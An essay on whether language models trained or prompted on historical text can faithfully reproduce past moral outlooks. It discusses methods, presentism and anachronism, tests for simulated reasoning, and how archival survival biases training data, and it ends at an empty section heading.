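# Can language models faithfully simulate the moral outlook of past eras?

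## How a language model is made to speak for the past

Historical simulation with language models means asking the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions as people of an earlier time would have. A user can ask what a Roman senator thought of slavery, or what a Manchester mill owner of 1840 thought of child labour, and get a fluent reply within seconds. Psychologists, economic historians and AI researchers have begun to ask whether such replies could serve as evidence about past morals, and some have built models for the purpose. Moral questions are a hard case because a wrong attitude in convincing period prose is much harder to catch than a wrong date, which a reader can look up.

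### What a language model does

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. Given the opening "The bailiff took him to the", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability: a high one for "prison", a tiny one for "trombone". To write, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

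P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Historians with access to a model's probabilities can use the formula to measure how probable the model makes a real sentence from 1820, without asking it to write anything.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large collection of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example that a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic English poetry can recognise new poems in that style and produce more.

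Predicting text involves more than style. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model continuing a story about two colleagues competing for the same job has to represent what each of them wants and believes. They call the characters a model learns to simulate in this way "personas". In historical work, the persona is the speaker the user asks for, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s".

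Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training is the later stage, usually including some fine-tuning, that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and converses. Developers use it to reward helpful and accurate replies and to discourage harmful ones. So when a user asks a model to speak as a defender of the slave trade, its developers may have trained it to avoid the kind of sentences such a person wrote.

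The prompt is the text a user supplies. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's makers mean to include no text in its training data. It limits how recent the text can be, but not how old. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913, most of them from the nineteenth century. When a user asks this model for a view from 1913, its answer therefore draws largely on writers who were dead by then.

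### Four routes to a voice from the past

The simplest method is to prompt a present-day model, trained mainly on recent text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a passage, told it that the passage came from a book published in 1913, and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so it retains what it learned from later text. Some replies in their experiments remarked that something was "not yet known" in 1914. In *History LLMs*, the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot un-know the war that followed. They think no prompt, however skilful, fully removes this hindsight.

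Fine-tuning a present-day model on period texts changes its weights and can cost very little. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens paid $29.50 to tune a commercial model on roughly 200 passages. The Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD*, an advertisement for a doctoral project on "simulating the dead", gives a larger example, MonadGPT. Its maker tuned a present-day model on 11,000 early modern texts in English, French and Latin so that it would imitate the language and ideas of the seventeenth century.

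A third method is to take a finished model and continue its pretraining, so that it learns to predict raw text from one period only. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *ProgressGym* with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing eighteen models. They then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions, using conversations chosen to belong to no particular time and convey no moral preference. Their whole historical collection comes to 38 gigabytes, or roughly ten billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. The thirteenth-century model was therefore trained on far more modern internet text than medieval text, and testing is needed to show how far the medieval training displaces what the model learned from the modern text.

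The last route is to train a new model on old texts alone. Such a period-trained model (also called a "vintage" or "history" model by its makers) has no modern pretraining to suppress, but it is smaller than commercial models. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens put the cost of their small prototype, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, at $1,440, and found it less coherent than the commercial models. Old text is also scarce, and much of it was digitized by error-prone scanning.

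Even this route does not fully exclude modern influence. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes. Post-training is a larger problem, because a model needs example questions and answers before it can converse, and these usually come from living people and present-day models. Luo and colleagues use the term "temporal leakage" for information or attitudes from after the cutoff that reach the model through its data, tuning or prompts. To limit this, they built the answers in their tuning examples from the words of pre-1913 documents. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suspect that some compromise is unavoidable, since there are no real conversations between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914 for a model to learn from.

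### The parts of a moral outlook

A moral outlook consists of the judgments that people of a time and place made about conduct, their reasons, the concepts they reasoned with, and how much they disagreed. A simulation is faithful if it matches all four without using later knowledge or values. Historians apply a stricter version of this standard when they judge each other's accounts.

In London around 1820, for example, imprisonment for debt was ordinary but contested. English law let a creditor have a debtor arrested on a sworn statement of the debt, before any trial, and hold him in the Fleet or Marshalsea prison after winning judgment. Parliament had set up a court in 1813 to release insolvent prisoners who gave up their property, but did not abolish most imprisonment for debt until 1869.

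Three invented Londoners illustrate the range of opinion on imprisonment for debt. A draper who sells on credit supports it, because without the fear of gaol a customer would hide his goods and ignore the bill. A clergyman who visits the prisons would allow it for a cheat but condemns it for a man ruined by illness. A radical journeyman opposes it because it gives one private man a magistrate's power over another who has committed no crime. Samuel Johnson had argued in 1758 that a creditor who lends in hope of profit shares the blame for a bad loan, and an opponent of imprisonment in 1820 could still use that argument.

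Suppose a model playing a London shopkeeper in 1820 replies that a creditor may not have a debtor imprisoned, because imprisonment for debt violates the debtor's human rights and traps families in a cycle of poverty. Some Londoners did oppose the practice, so a test that scored only yes or no would give the answer full marks. But the reason belongs to a later century. An opponent in 1820 was more likely to say that the law punished misfortune as though it were fraud, or that a man in the Marshalsea prison could not earn the money he owed. He might well have talked of rights too, perhaps the liberty of the subject, so the error is easy to miss. The modern phrase resembles the period one but means something different.

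A reply can express sympathies that are right for its date and still use the wrong concepts. Under the law of 1820, only traders could become bankrupt. A half-pay officer who could not meet his debts was an insolvent, with different remedies, so a reply that advises him to "declare bankruptcy" recommends something he could not legally do.

A single reply can't show how widely opinions varied in a past era. If a researcher asks a model the same question two hundred times and it answers as a compassionate clergyman every time, the replies can be accurate about clergymen and still leave out the views of drapers. This loss of variety is called flattening. A related problem is caricature, which exaggerates whatever makes a group look different from others. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. It warns that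 asking for a "Victorian" perspective brings "stilted references to propriety", and notes that people in 1876 differed among themselves as much as people do in 2026. Every question in the test therefore comes with a more specific context, such as a genre, an occupation or a date of publication.

### Who wants such simulations

Students and casual users are the largest group of users, though not the most discussed in the literature. They can ask any chatbot what Victorians thought about a social problem, and Underwood, Qiu and colleagues built their test partly because such users can't easily tell an accurate answer from a caricature. Teachers have an interest too. A 2024 article in Reason on historians' use of AI suggests that these systems can help students grasp how people in other eras lived and thought.

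Researchers want something more demanding. Göttlich and colleagues hope to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs backwards in time, and to study how people reasoned about a future they could not see. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens ask whether New Woman novels, which were about independent women, changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. The novels plausibly did, but nobody can rerun the century without them. In principle, one could tune one model with those novels and another without them, then compare what the two produce about marriage.

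AI researchers have their own reasons for building these models. Qiu and colleagues want to learn how moral beliefs have changed, because they fear that AI systems trained on today's values will entrench today's mistakes. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, are drawn partly by the daydream of talking to someone from the past and partly by scientific interest. A model trained on nothing later than 1930 can be used to test how well language models predict later events or arrive at later inventions. A model could work well for these tests and still be a poor guide to the morals of its period.

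### The proposal to question the dead

The most ambitious use comes from psychology. Psychologists study people through questionnaires and experiments, which can't be given to the dead. Large surveys of values are recent. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* notes that the World Values Survey goes back only a few decades. For earlier periods, psychologists have relied on indirect evidence such as divorce records, crime figures and the words in books.

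In October 2024, Michael Varnum, Nicolas Baumard, Mohammad Atari and Kurt Gray proposed a way round this in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that "Historical Large Language Models", trained on collections of historical writing, could supply populations of simulated participants. In principle, they wrote, the responses of these "faux individuals" can reflect the psychology of past societies.

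Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes passages suggesting that researchers might compare how far Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, in which players divide or pool money, or explore what ancient Persians and medieval Europeans thought about gender roles. The Prairie Institute's later advertisement uses the term "virtual ancestors" and adds authoritarianism, concern for purity and belief in free will to the list of things to measure. Varnum described a further aim in an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*. Some psychological patterns, such as differences between men and women in the relationships they prefer, appear in surveys across the world today. Finding them in societies of hundreds or thousands of years ago would strengthen the case that they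 are part of human nature.

He was optimistic because of research on living people. In one study, he said, researchers used simulated participants to repeat 70 large survey experiments, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. That correlation is striking, but the researchers could calculate it only because real people had answered the same questions. No such answers exist for the Vikings. The study shows that models trained on recent text can approximate recent people's responses in experiments of that type, but extending this result to the tenth century relies on analogy.

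Varnum and his colleagues acknowledged the proposal's largest weakness, which is that surviving texts are probably not a representative sample of the people who lived at the time. This could make it hard to generalise from the models. In the interview, Varnum said that for most of human history nobody could read or write, and that the writing that survives leans towards the educated and the elite. He suggested two corrections and called both imperfect. Researchers could adjust or reweight the simulated answers using what psychologists know about the effects of social class today, or they could compare the results with other historical evidence. The first correction assumes that class shaped minds in ancient Rome, for example, roughly as it does now, which is something researchers were supposed to use the models to find out. The second is sounder, but it works best where historians already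 know a good deal.

Varnum also called the idea "forward-looking and kind of speculative", and said that to his knowledge nobody had yet tested such models with modern surveys or experiments. He expected the work to begin with the last 100 or 150 years, and most period-trained models since then do have training data that ends between the late nineteenth century and the 1930s. Some of the people who use these models have become wary of calling them participants. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which living volunteers conversed with a model of 1930, warns against treating such a model as a person sampled from a historical population.

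Underwood, Qiu and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt than the sampling problem, that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them. A model trained on enough text from the London of 1820 may have learned how people there reasoned about debt, well enough to give a sound answer to a question that nobody at the time put in quite that form. Or it may have learned how they sounded, and fill in the rest with modern opinion or stock ideas about the period. Either model could write a fluent paragraph about the Marshalsea debtors' prison, so such a paragraph could be a reconstruction of the period's moral outlook or a pastiche that sounds like the period's writing but lacks its substance.

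## What historians ask of an account of past morals

Historians often have to decide whether a colleague's fluent account of past beliefs is a reconstruction or a pastiche. They usually call this failure presentism, which means reading or judging the past through present-day assumptions. An anachronism is a single slip of this kind, which puts a fact, word, concept or attitude in a period that did not have it. Jardine (2003) mentions a famous one, the clock in the ancient Rome of Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*.

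### The Whig interpretation

The best-known attack on presentism, Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), appeared before the word was in common use. Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, criticised colleagues who studied the past with constant reference to the present. The Whigs were the English party that had championed Parliament against the crown. By the "Whig interpretation" Butterfield meant the habit of siding with Protestants and Whigs, praising successful revolutions and finding principles of progress everywhere. A historian with this habit divides people in the past into those who helped progress and those who hindered it, and so tells a story that leads neatly to the historian's own day.

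Butterfield thought Whig history got causes wrong. The modern world came out of the clash between Luther and his Catholic opponents, in forms that both sides might have hated. He also thought Whig history made historians stop before they understood the past. The Whig historian asks whom to thank for religious liberty, while a historian studying the sixteenth century is more likely to ask why people then were so prone to persecution. Butterfield doubted that historians were competent to explain where religious liberty came from until they could answer that second question.

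The same demand applies to a simulation. If a model argues eloquently against imprisonment for debt in 1820 but gives the creditors no motive except greed, it has reproduced the side that later won and left out the reasons that kept the law in force for another half-century. Butterfield complained that historians had used far more imagination to understand Whigs and revolutionaries than to understand conservatives and reactionaries, for whom it was most needed.

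Butterfield also noticed that specialists deep in an archive forget the present and become absorbed in useless things, such as Marie Antoinette's ear-ring, but slide back into Whig history when they have to summarise, because "what matters to us" is a handy rule for deciding what to leave out. A chatbot's 200-word answer on what the Victorians thought about poverty is a drastic summary, and the model presumably learned to write it from many other summaries. Knowing about this error is weak protection against it, since Butterfield himself later wrote Whiggish books about England and about science, as Armitage (2022) points out in *In Defense of Presentism*.

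### Concepts a period did not have

Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, turned the complaint into a rule that nobody can be said to have meant or done something that they could never have accepted as a description of what they meant or did. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators argued over whether Marsilius held a doctrine of the separation of powers. That doctrine concerns the conditions of political freedom and grew out of an argument about the fall of the Roman Republic first made some two centuries after his death. Marsilius was following Aristotle on a different subject. Even the commentators who denied that he held the doctrine were assessing his part in a debate he could not have known about.

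Skinner's rule is also a reason not to criticise past authors for having "failed" to reach an idea, since people can fail only at what they could have attempted. He wanted historians to work out instead what an author was doing in writing a sentence, such as giving a warning, making a concession or telling a joke. Alexander's *The Triumvirate of the Cambridge School* quotes the slogan "we should study not the meanings of the words, but their use". It also reports a 1980 criticism that Skinner's own major history contradicted many of these precepts. Lamb's *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* argues that the flaws in Skinner's position resemble the ones he found in his opponents. These are objections to Skinner's larger programme, which treats historical understanding as the only good understanding of a text, but his narrower rule about what historians may attribute to the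 dead is easier to defend.

By that rule, the simulated London shopkeeper who objects to debtors' prison on grounds of human rights is a failure, because no shopkeeper of 1820 could have recognised the modern idea as his own. The rule also complicates the plan to give modern psychological questionnaires to simulated Romans. A researcher may reasonably describe Roman attitudes as authoritarian in the researcher's own voice, but reporting that Romans agreed or disagreed with a modern statement about authoritarianism credits them with an opinion in a debate they never had. The philosopher Richard Rorty distinguished two ways of approaching dead thinkers. Historians can try to work out what these thinkers, with no later education, would have said to their contemporaries, and might eventually agree on the answer. Philosophers also imagine teaching a dead thinker later ideas and arguing with the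 result, and Rorty expected no such agreement about that. Researchers who give simulated Romans a modern questionnaire treat them as if they had already learned those later ideas.

The French historian Lucien Febvre had made a stronger claim in *The Problem of Unbelief in the Sixteenth Century* (1942). An earlier scholar had read the comic writer François Rabelais as a secret atheist. Febvre replied that Rabelais could hardly have been an atheist in the modern sense. Religion shaped birth, work, marriage and death, and the French of his day lacked words such as "absolute", "relative", "abstract" and "causality" that Febvre thought reasoned unbelief required. People called each other atheists, but Febvre read the word mainly as an insult.

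Many historians think he went too far. Carlo Ginzburg's *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976) follows a sixteenth-century Italian miller who told the Inquisition that the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms from milk, and that the angels had appeared in it like worms. His case makes it hard to be confident about what "sixteenth-century people" were unable to think. In *Can We Ascribe to Past Thinkers Concepts They Had No Linguistic Means*, Prudovsky (1997) defends the historian Alexandre Koyré for crediting Galileo with the concept of "inertial mass", a body's resistance to acceleration, although neither Galileo nor his contemporaries had the language to express it. Prudovsky argues against reading the ban on anachronism so strictly that a thinker can have only the concepts that the conventions of his society allow.

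A list of forbidden words will catch only some errors in a simulated answer, because an answer can avoid every modern term and still reason in a modern way. Someone in 1820 may also have had a moral idea with no settled name, but anyone who claims this should be able to point to where that person's arguments use it.

An account of past morals can also go wrong when an old word survives with a new meaning. In *An Autobiography* (1939), R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and archaeologist, mocked scholars who translated a Greek word as "ought" and then complained that the Greeks had a mistaken theory of moral obligation. He compared them to a man who believes that "trireme", an oared warship, is the Greek for "steamer", and concludes that the Greeks were very confused about steamers. Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* raises the same worry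 about "rights", and asks whether a model can distinguish what John Locke meant by the word from its meaning in the Geneva Convention.

### Thinking a thought again

Collingwood also argued, in *The Idea of History* (published posthumously in 1946), that a historian of thought has to re-enact past thinking in his own mind. A historian reading a Roman emperor's edict, for example, has to be able to translate it, but he also has to see the situation the emperor was trying to deal with, consider what else the emperor might have done, and work through the reasons for choosing this course as though the decision were his own.

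Historians ask for more than imitation. Armitage recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a modern writer, Pierre Menard, sets out to compose *Don Quixote* afresh and arrives at Cervantes's exact words. The words now mean something different, because a twentieth-century man has chosen to write in seventeenth-century Spanish. A language model can likewise produce a sentence that a pamphleteer might have published in 1820, but the sentence was not part of any dispute at the time. Historians should treat it as a hypothesis about what somebody might have said.

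It is unclear whether a language model re-enacts anything in Collingwood's sense, but his account suggests a practical check that doesn't depend on the answer. Someone who has grasped the reasons behind a judgment can apply them when the facts change. The clergyman who visits the debtors' prisons should become harsher if the debtor has hidden his silver, and gentler if the debtor has been ill. A model that gives the same compassionate paragraph in both cases has learned how such clergymen sounded but not the reasons behind their judgments.

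### Traditions newer than they look

Past writers also got their own past wrong. *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects cases in which people presented a recently created practice as ancient. Hobsbawm's introduction defines invented traditions as rule-governed ritual or symbolic practices that teach values by repetition and so imply continuity with the past. He contrasts them with custom, which in older societies could change with circumstances as long as it appeared to follow precedent.

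Hugh Trevor-Roper's chapter on the Scottish Highlands argues that the short kilt dates from around 1730, when Thomas Rawlinson, an English Quaker who had an iron furnace there, wanted his workers to wear something more practical than the long belted plaid. Separate tartans for each clan came later. They owed much to the pageantry that Walter Scott arranged for George IV's visit to Edinburgh in 1822, to cloth manufacturers with patterns to sell, and to two brothers who published a book of clan tartans in 1842, based on a supposedly sixteenth-century manuscript that scholars regard as a forgery. Others have disputed how much credit Rawlinson deserves, but the late date of the clan tartans is better established.

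Ranger's own chapter, on colonial Africa, bears more directly on morals. British officials wanted to govern through "customary law", so they asked chiefs and older men what it was. Elders appealed to tradition to keep control of land and labour against the young, men to keep control over women, and paramount chiefs to extend their authority over their subjects. Rules about marriage and obedience that people had argued over and adjusted became fixed, and courts enforced them as though they had always existed.

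Ranger later revised this account. In a 1993 essay he wrote that "invention" made the process sound like a single event in which Europeans acted and Africans accepted the result. He came to prefer "imagination", which allowed for the many Africans who went on arguing about what their traditions were. Thomas Spear went further in the *Journal of African History* in 2003, arguing that colonial rulers could not make up whatever they liked, because a tradition that local people did not recognise gave a chief no authority. On Spear's view, a colonial record of custom may well preserve something older, and historians have to establish how much in each case.

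Simulation is difficult because a period text is good evidence for its writers' beliefs but can be poor evidence for the time it describes. A model trained only on texts up to 1913 will have learned confident statements about the age-old marriage customs of African peoples. If a researcher asks it to speak as a district officer of 1910, it should repeat them, because such officers believed them. The same statements could badly mislead a researcher who asks it to speak as a villager of 1810, and the model would contain no later scholarship to correct them.

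Later writers also invent customs for past periods. Many people believe that the Victorians covered the legs of their pianos out of modesty. The usual source is *A Diary in America* (1839), in which the English novelist Frederick Marryat wrote that he had seen a piano in frilled trousers at an American school for young ladies. In *Inventing the Victorians* (2001), Matthew Sweet argued that the British told the story as a joke about American prudery, and that later generations came to tell it about the Victorians. A simulated British matron who covers her piano legs would seem authentic to many readers, but she would reflect later ideas about the Victorians more than any known household.

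The writer in Inference Magazine asked several AI systems why anyone would sail across the open sea in a Viking longboat, and wanted an answer that would have made sense to the Vikings. The replies were full of Romantic ideas about the sublimity of nature. He named no models and gave no counts, so this is an anecdote, but it fits the pattern. Poets and painters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries gave the North much of its image of wild grandeur, and the recent text that models are trained on includes writing they influenced.

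A simulated account of past morals could also come to be accepted as tradition. In colonial Africa, an elder's self-interested account gained authority once an official had written it down and a court had cited it. A chatbot's replies as a "Roman matron" or "village elder" might similarly pass from a lesson plan or museum label into other people's writing, and then into the training text of later models. First-person replies make this more likely because they read like testimony.

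### Whether anyone now can voice a past morality

Some readers will suspect that the whole enterprise is impossible, for historians as well as for machines. The argument for this can be set out in steps:

1. Moral words take their meaning from the practices of the people who use them. "Honour" means one thing where gentlemen fight duels and another where they sue.
2. To voice a past morality faithfully, a speaker must use its words with the meaning they had then.
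3. People alive today learned their moral words from present practices and cannot unlearn them.
4. Therefore nobody in the present can voice a past morality.

A present-day model inherits the third premise from its training text. A period-trained model partly avoids it because it learned its language from texts of the period. But people today write its questions and interpret its answers, and it learned about duels only from text, without the experience of having a reputation at stake.

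The first premise is plausible, but if the meanings of another age were completely closed to us, as its strongest form claims, nobody could discover that the meaning of "honour" had changed. Butterfield similarly argued that historians have to assume they can enter to some degree into minds unlike their own, because otherwise people could not understand their neighbours or their ancestors. His examples were a living Catholic priest and an atheist orator in Hyde Park. The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because people do learn second languages, including words with no equivalent in their first, without forgetting the first.

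The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer gave a more radical reply in *Truth and Method* (1960). He thought that nobody could understand anything without prior expectations, whereas the sceptic assumes that real understanding would mean leaving the present standpoint behind. A reader comes to an old text with a "horizon", meaning everything visible from where the reader stands. When some of the reader's expectations don't fit the text, the reader revises them and the horizon shifts. Understanding joins the reader's horizon with the text's, so it always includes something of the reader's own time. On this view, the sceptic is right that people understand the past from a present standpoint, but wrong to conclude that this prevents them from understanding it.

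E. D. Hirsch, an American literary theorist, objected that a reader cannot join two perspectives without first having some grasp of the original one. If so, a reader can get the original perspective right or wrong before joining it to another. Hirsch's objection seems sound and compatible with much of what Gadamer wrote. An account of a past morality is a kind of translation. No translation is the same as the original, but some are plainly better than others, and people who know both languages can usually explain why.

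Armitage takes a similar position as a historian. Historians have to put past ideas into words that present readers can follow, and he recommends a "controlled" anachronism, which uses a modern comparison while making clear how the past differed. A historian can mark that difference with quotations, notes and remarks such as "as we would now put it". When a chatbot answers in the first person as a Manchester mill owner, it gives period beliefs and modern paraphrase in the same voice, so the reader cannot tell them apart.

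### Moral judgment and the present

Few historians think they should stop judging the past altogether. Lynn Hunt, then president of the American Historical Association, warned in a much-cited 2002 article in its magazine, Perspectives on History, that presentism at its worst encourages self-congratulation. She wrote that it lets modern readers feel superior every time they find that the Greeks had slavery, David Hume was a racist or European women endorsed empire. She still thought such findings relevant, and she rejected complete relativism. When her students read Hegel's lectures on history, they begin by looking down on his racist remarks about Africa, then realise that their confidence in knowing better because they came later is Hegel's own idea. Hunt asked historians to keep a "fruitful tension" between present concerns and respect for the past.

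The subject caused a public row in August 2022, when James Sweet, then the association's president, complained in Perspectives on History that historians were reading the past through present-day concerns about race, gender, sexuality, nationalism and capitalism, and ignoring the values people held in their own times. One of his examples was a tour of Elmina Castle, a former slave-trading post in Ghana. The guide had shaped the tour for African American visitors, though less than one percent of the Africans who passed through Elmina arrived in North America. The guide also left out African warfare and slave-holding. The column angered many members, and two days after it appeared Sweet apologised. He said he regretted giving the impression that questions arising from grief and memory mattered less than those asked from positions of power.

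Priya Satia, a historian at Stanford, replied in Perspectives on History that Sweet had not named any academic historian guilty of the fault. She mainly argued that people with little power sometimes held values closer to ours than their rulers did, so a historian who listens only to the powerful will make the past look more foreign than it was. Indian rebels in 1857, for example, recorded their fury at everyday British racism, so race was a "contemporary social justice issue" for them. Malcolm Foley, who studies lynching and Christianity, argued in the same publication that present moral concerns rightly shape the questions historians ask. He added that historians should show how far the past resembled the present, without assuming likeness or difference in advance.

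Armitage makes the dispute less heated by distinguishing between how historians choose a subject and how they interpret it. A historian may openly choose a subject because of a present injustice without interpreting it in terms that people of the time would not have recognised. He adds that reconstructing the reasoning of people who committed massacres does not mean approving of what they did.

In simulation, this defence of presentism applies to the researcher's questions and final judgment, but not to the simulated answers. A researcher may ask about the slave trade because of its effects today, and may condemn what the simulated trader replies, but the trader must not condemn himself by twenty-first-century standards. Satia's argument guards against the opposite mistake of excluding every opinion that sounds modern. Many enslaved people condemned slavery, and a model trained to avoid such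 opinions would leave out their views. A view that sounds modern is an anachronism only if nobody in the speaker's position could have held it, which researchers have to determine from evidence of the period.

### Five tests

These arguments give us five tests of a simulated moral outlook. A case from the century Butterfield had in mind shows how they work. In October 1553 the authorities of Geneva burned Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician, for heresy, chiefly for denying the Trinity. Suppose a model answers questions about the execution as a Protestant minister in Switzerland in 1554.

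Verdicts are the easiest part of an account to check. The Swiss churches that Geneva consulted had condemned Servetus, and John Calvin published a defence of the punishment. We should therefore expect a typical minister to approve, perhaps with some unease about the burning, since Calvin had asked for a beheading instead.

The minister also needs reasons that someone at the time could have found convincing. He might argue that heresy destroys souls, which is worse than killing bodies, and that a magistrate who tolerates blasphemy invites God's anger on the whole city. If he talks only about keeping order and holding on to power, the model has given him a modern explanation of persecution instead of a persecutor's own reasons. A good way to test the reasons is to change the case, for example by having Servetus recant at the last moment, and check whether the minister's verdict changes as his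 reasons imply it should.

To test the concepts, historians ask whether the minister could have recognised the terms of his own answer. He could not have recognised "freedom of expression". "Conscience" needs more care, because sixteenth-century Protestants used the word constantly but often meant a conscience bound by Scripture, with no general licence to believe as one likes.

A researcher needs many replies to test whether a model reproduces the disagreement within a period. Sebastian Castellio, a scholar in Basel, attacked the execution of Michael Servetus and wrote that to kill a man is not to defend a doctrine but to kill a man. Some simulated Protestants should share his view, but half would be too many for the period. The right proportion is hard to know because the surviving texts over-represent people who could write and publish. A simulated Castellio must also pass the other tests.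 The real one argued as a Christian, from the uncertainty of the disputed doctrines and the mercy of Christ, so a model that turns him into a secular liberal repeats the Whig error of reading present values into the past.

The last test is whether the account keeps out later knowledge. Nobody in 1554 knew that toleration would win or that Servetus would have monuments. Obvious slips, such as a mention of the Enlightenment, are easy to spot. Hindsight can also show in the tone, as when a minister sounds defensive about a practice that few around him had challenged, or when Castellio sounds calm, as if he knew that later generations would agree with him.

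## Whose moral views the surviving texts record

Between about 1760 and 1880, some labouring couples in England ended their marriages by public sale. The husband led his wife to market with a halter round her neck and sold her to another man, often one she had already chosen. The historian E. P. Thompson collected more than two hundred authentic cases for *Customs in Common* (1991) and argued that many participants regarded the ritual as a kind of divorce. The law did not recognise it, but until 1857 a legal divorce with the right to remarry required a private Act of Parliament. Newspapers mostly treated the sales as a disgrace, so a researcher studying what the English of 1820 thought of them will find plenty of condemnation and very little from anyone who took part.

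### From a belief to a training text

Suppose a farm labourer's wife in 1820 thinks a sale is a fair end to a bad marriage. She might tell a neighbour, but probably not the vicar or the magistrate's clerk, who were more likely to write it down. Other beliefs go unrecorded because everyone shares them, so nobody needs to state them. The historian Benjamin Breen argued more generally, in a February 2026 essay on knocking on wood, that people never write down most of human nature, so machines can't learn it from text.

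A labouring woman in early nineteenth-century England probably could not have written down her own moral views. Around 1840, when officials began counting, about half the brides in England and Wales signed the marriage register with a mark instead of a name, and signing a name is much easier than writing an argument. Even fewer people's views reached print, because publishers needed work they could expect to sell. From 1815 to 1836, a stamp duty of fourpence a copy put legal newspapers beyond most labourers' means.

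Much of what people did write down or print has since disappeared. Families burned letters and penny ballads ended up as wrapping paper, while libraries bound and shelved sermons and parliamentary debates. Digitisation adds further bias. According to an article on beSpacific, the historian Lara Putnam worried that digitised sources favour English, wealthy nations and above all official records. Even a scanned letter may be no use for training, because nobody has transcribed most of the handwritten sources that libraries have digitised (Polay, Farr and Jack, *The Archive is Not a Toy*, 2026).

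Finally, developers choose which of the surviving texts to use. Polay and colleagues criticise Talkie, the model with a 1930 cutoff, because its makers apparently used only printed English. David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's makers, said on a podcast that 1930 was the latest date with "almost zero legal headaches". A cutoff also excludes testimony that people gave late in life. Between 1936 and 1938, the US government's Federal Writers' Project interviewed more than 2,300 formerly enslaved Americans. The interviews have serious faults, including that most of the interviewers were white Southerners, but they are the largest body of such testimony. A model that stops at 1930 is not trained on any of it.

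These losses multiply. Suppose a gentleman's opinion is twice as likely as a labourer's to pass each of six steps: being voiced within a writer's hearing, written down, printed, kept, digitised and selected for training. The gentleman's opinion is then 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to reach the model. The factor of two is invented, but the example shows how a modest advantage at each step can fill the training data almost entirely with one group's opinions.

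### How silences enter the record

Fire and damp account for some of the loss, but Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, focused more on the role of power. He argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what mattered. A chatbot's reply belongs to the narrative stage, since it turns a mass of text into one account, and most of the silences are already in place by then.

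Trouillot's main case is the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and founded an independent state in 1804. He argued that the revolution was unthinkable to Western observers even as it happened, so the sources they wrote already treated it as insignificant. In 1790 a colonist named La Barre wrote to his wife that the enslaved were tranquil and that a revolt was impossible. A model trained on letters like his could give a fair account of what colonists believed. But if a researcher asked what the enslaved thought of their condition, the model's answer might well be that they were content.

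Trouillot warned that different silences need different remedies. When he wrote about a forgotten colonel of the revolution who had been a slave, he found the evidence in sources that historians already had, and had only to rearrange it. For the revolution as a whole, he offered no new facts but compared writings of the time with later histories to show what their authors had been unable to take seriously. Digitising more documents would help researchers find more people like the colonel. It would do much less to correct La Barre's mistake, since more letters from colonists would make a model more likely to repeat it.

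### Seventy self-descriptions

An informal test gives some idea of who is left after this process. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (April 2026), Breen asked 70 separate runs of Talkie for their profession, age and place of residence. The speakers were overwhelmingly male, and a surprising number lived in London. Their occupations included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (typesetter).

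For comparison, the 1851 census found about 13 percent of the people of England and Wales in London and slightly more women than men, and the most common occupations were farm work and domestic service. Breen gives no counts, so nobody can calculate how far the model's speakers differ from that population. The test also measures only which speaker appears by default. Talkie's makers taught it to converse partly from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, and Breen thinks these made it sound more like someone in a late Victorian parlour. A user who asked for a Yorkshire dairymaid would get one, but it would be harder to give her a dairymaid's opinions, because most of what the model has read about dairymaids was written by other people.

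A default speaker matters most when users don't notice it. Polay and colleagues asked Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Its answer was that it would not, and that Black and white people should be kept apart. Many white Americans of 1930 would have given that answer. But the reply contains no hint that anyone disagreed, even though W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black professor, had by then been publishing for more than thirty years.

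### Language and empire

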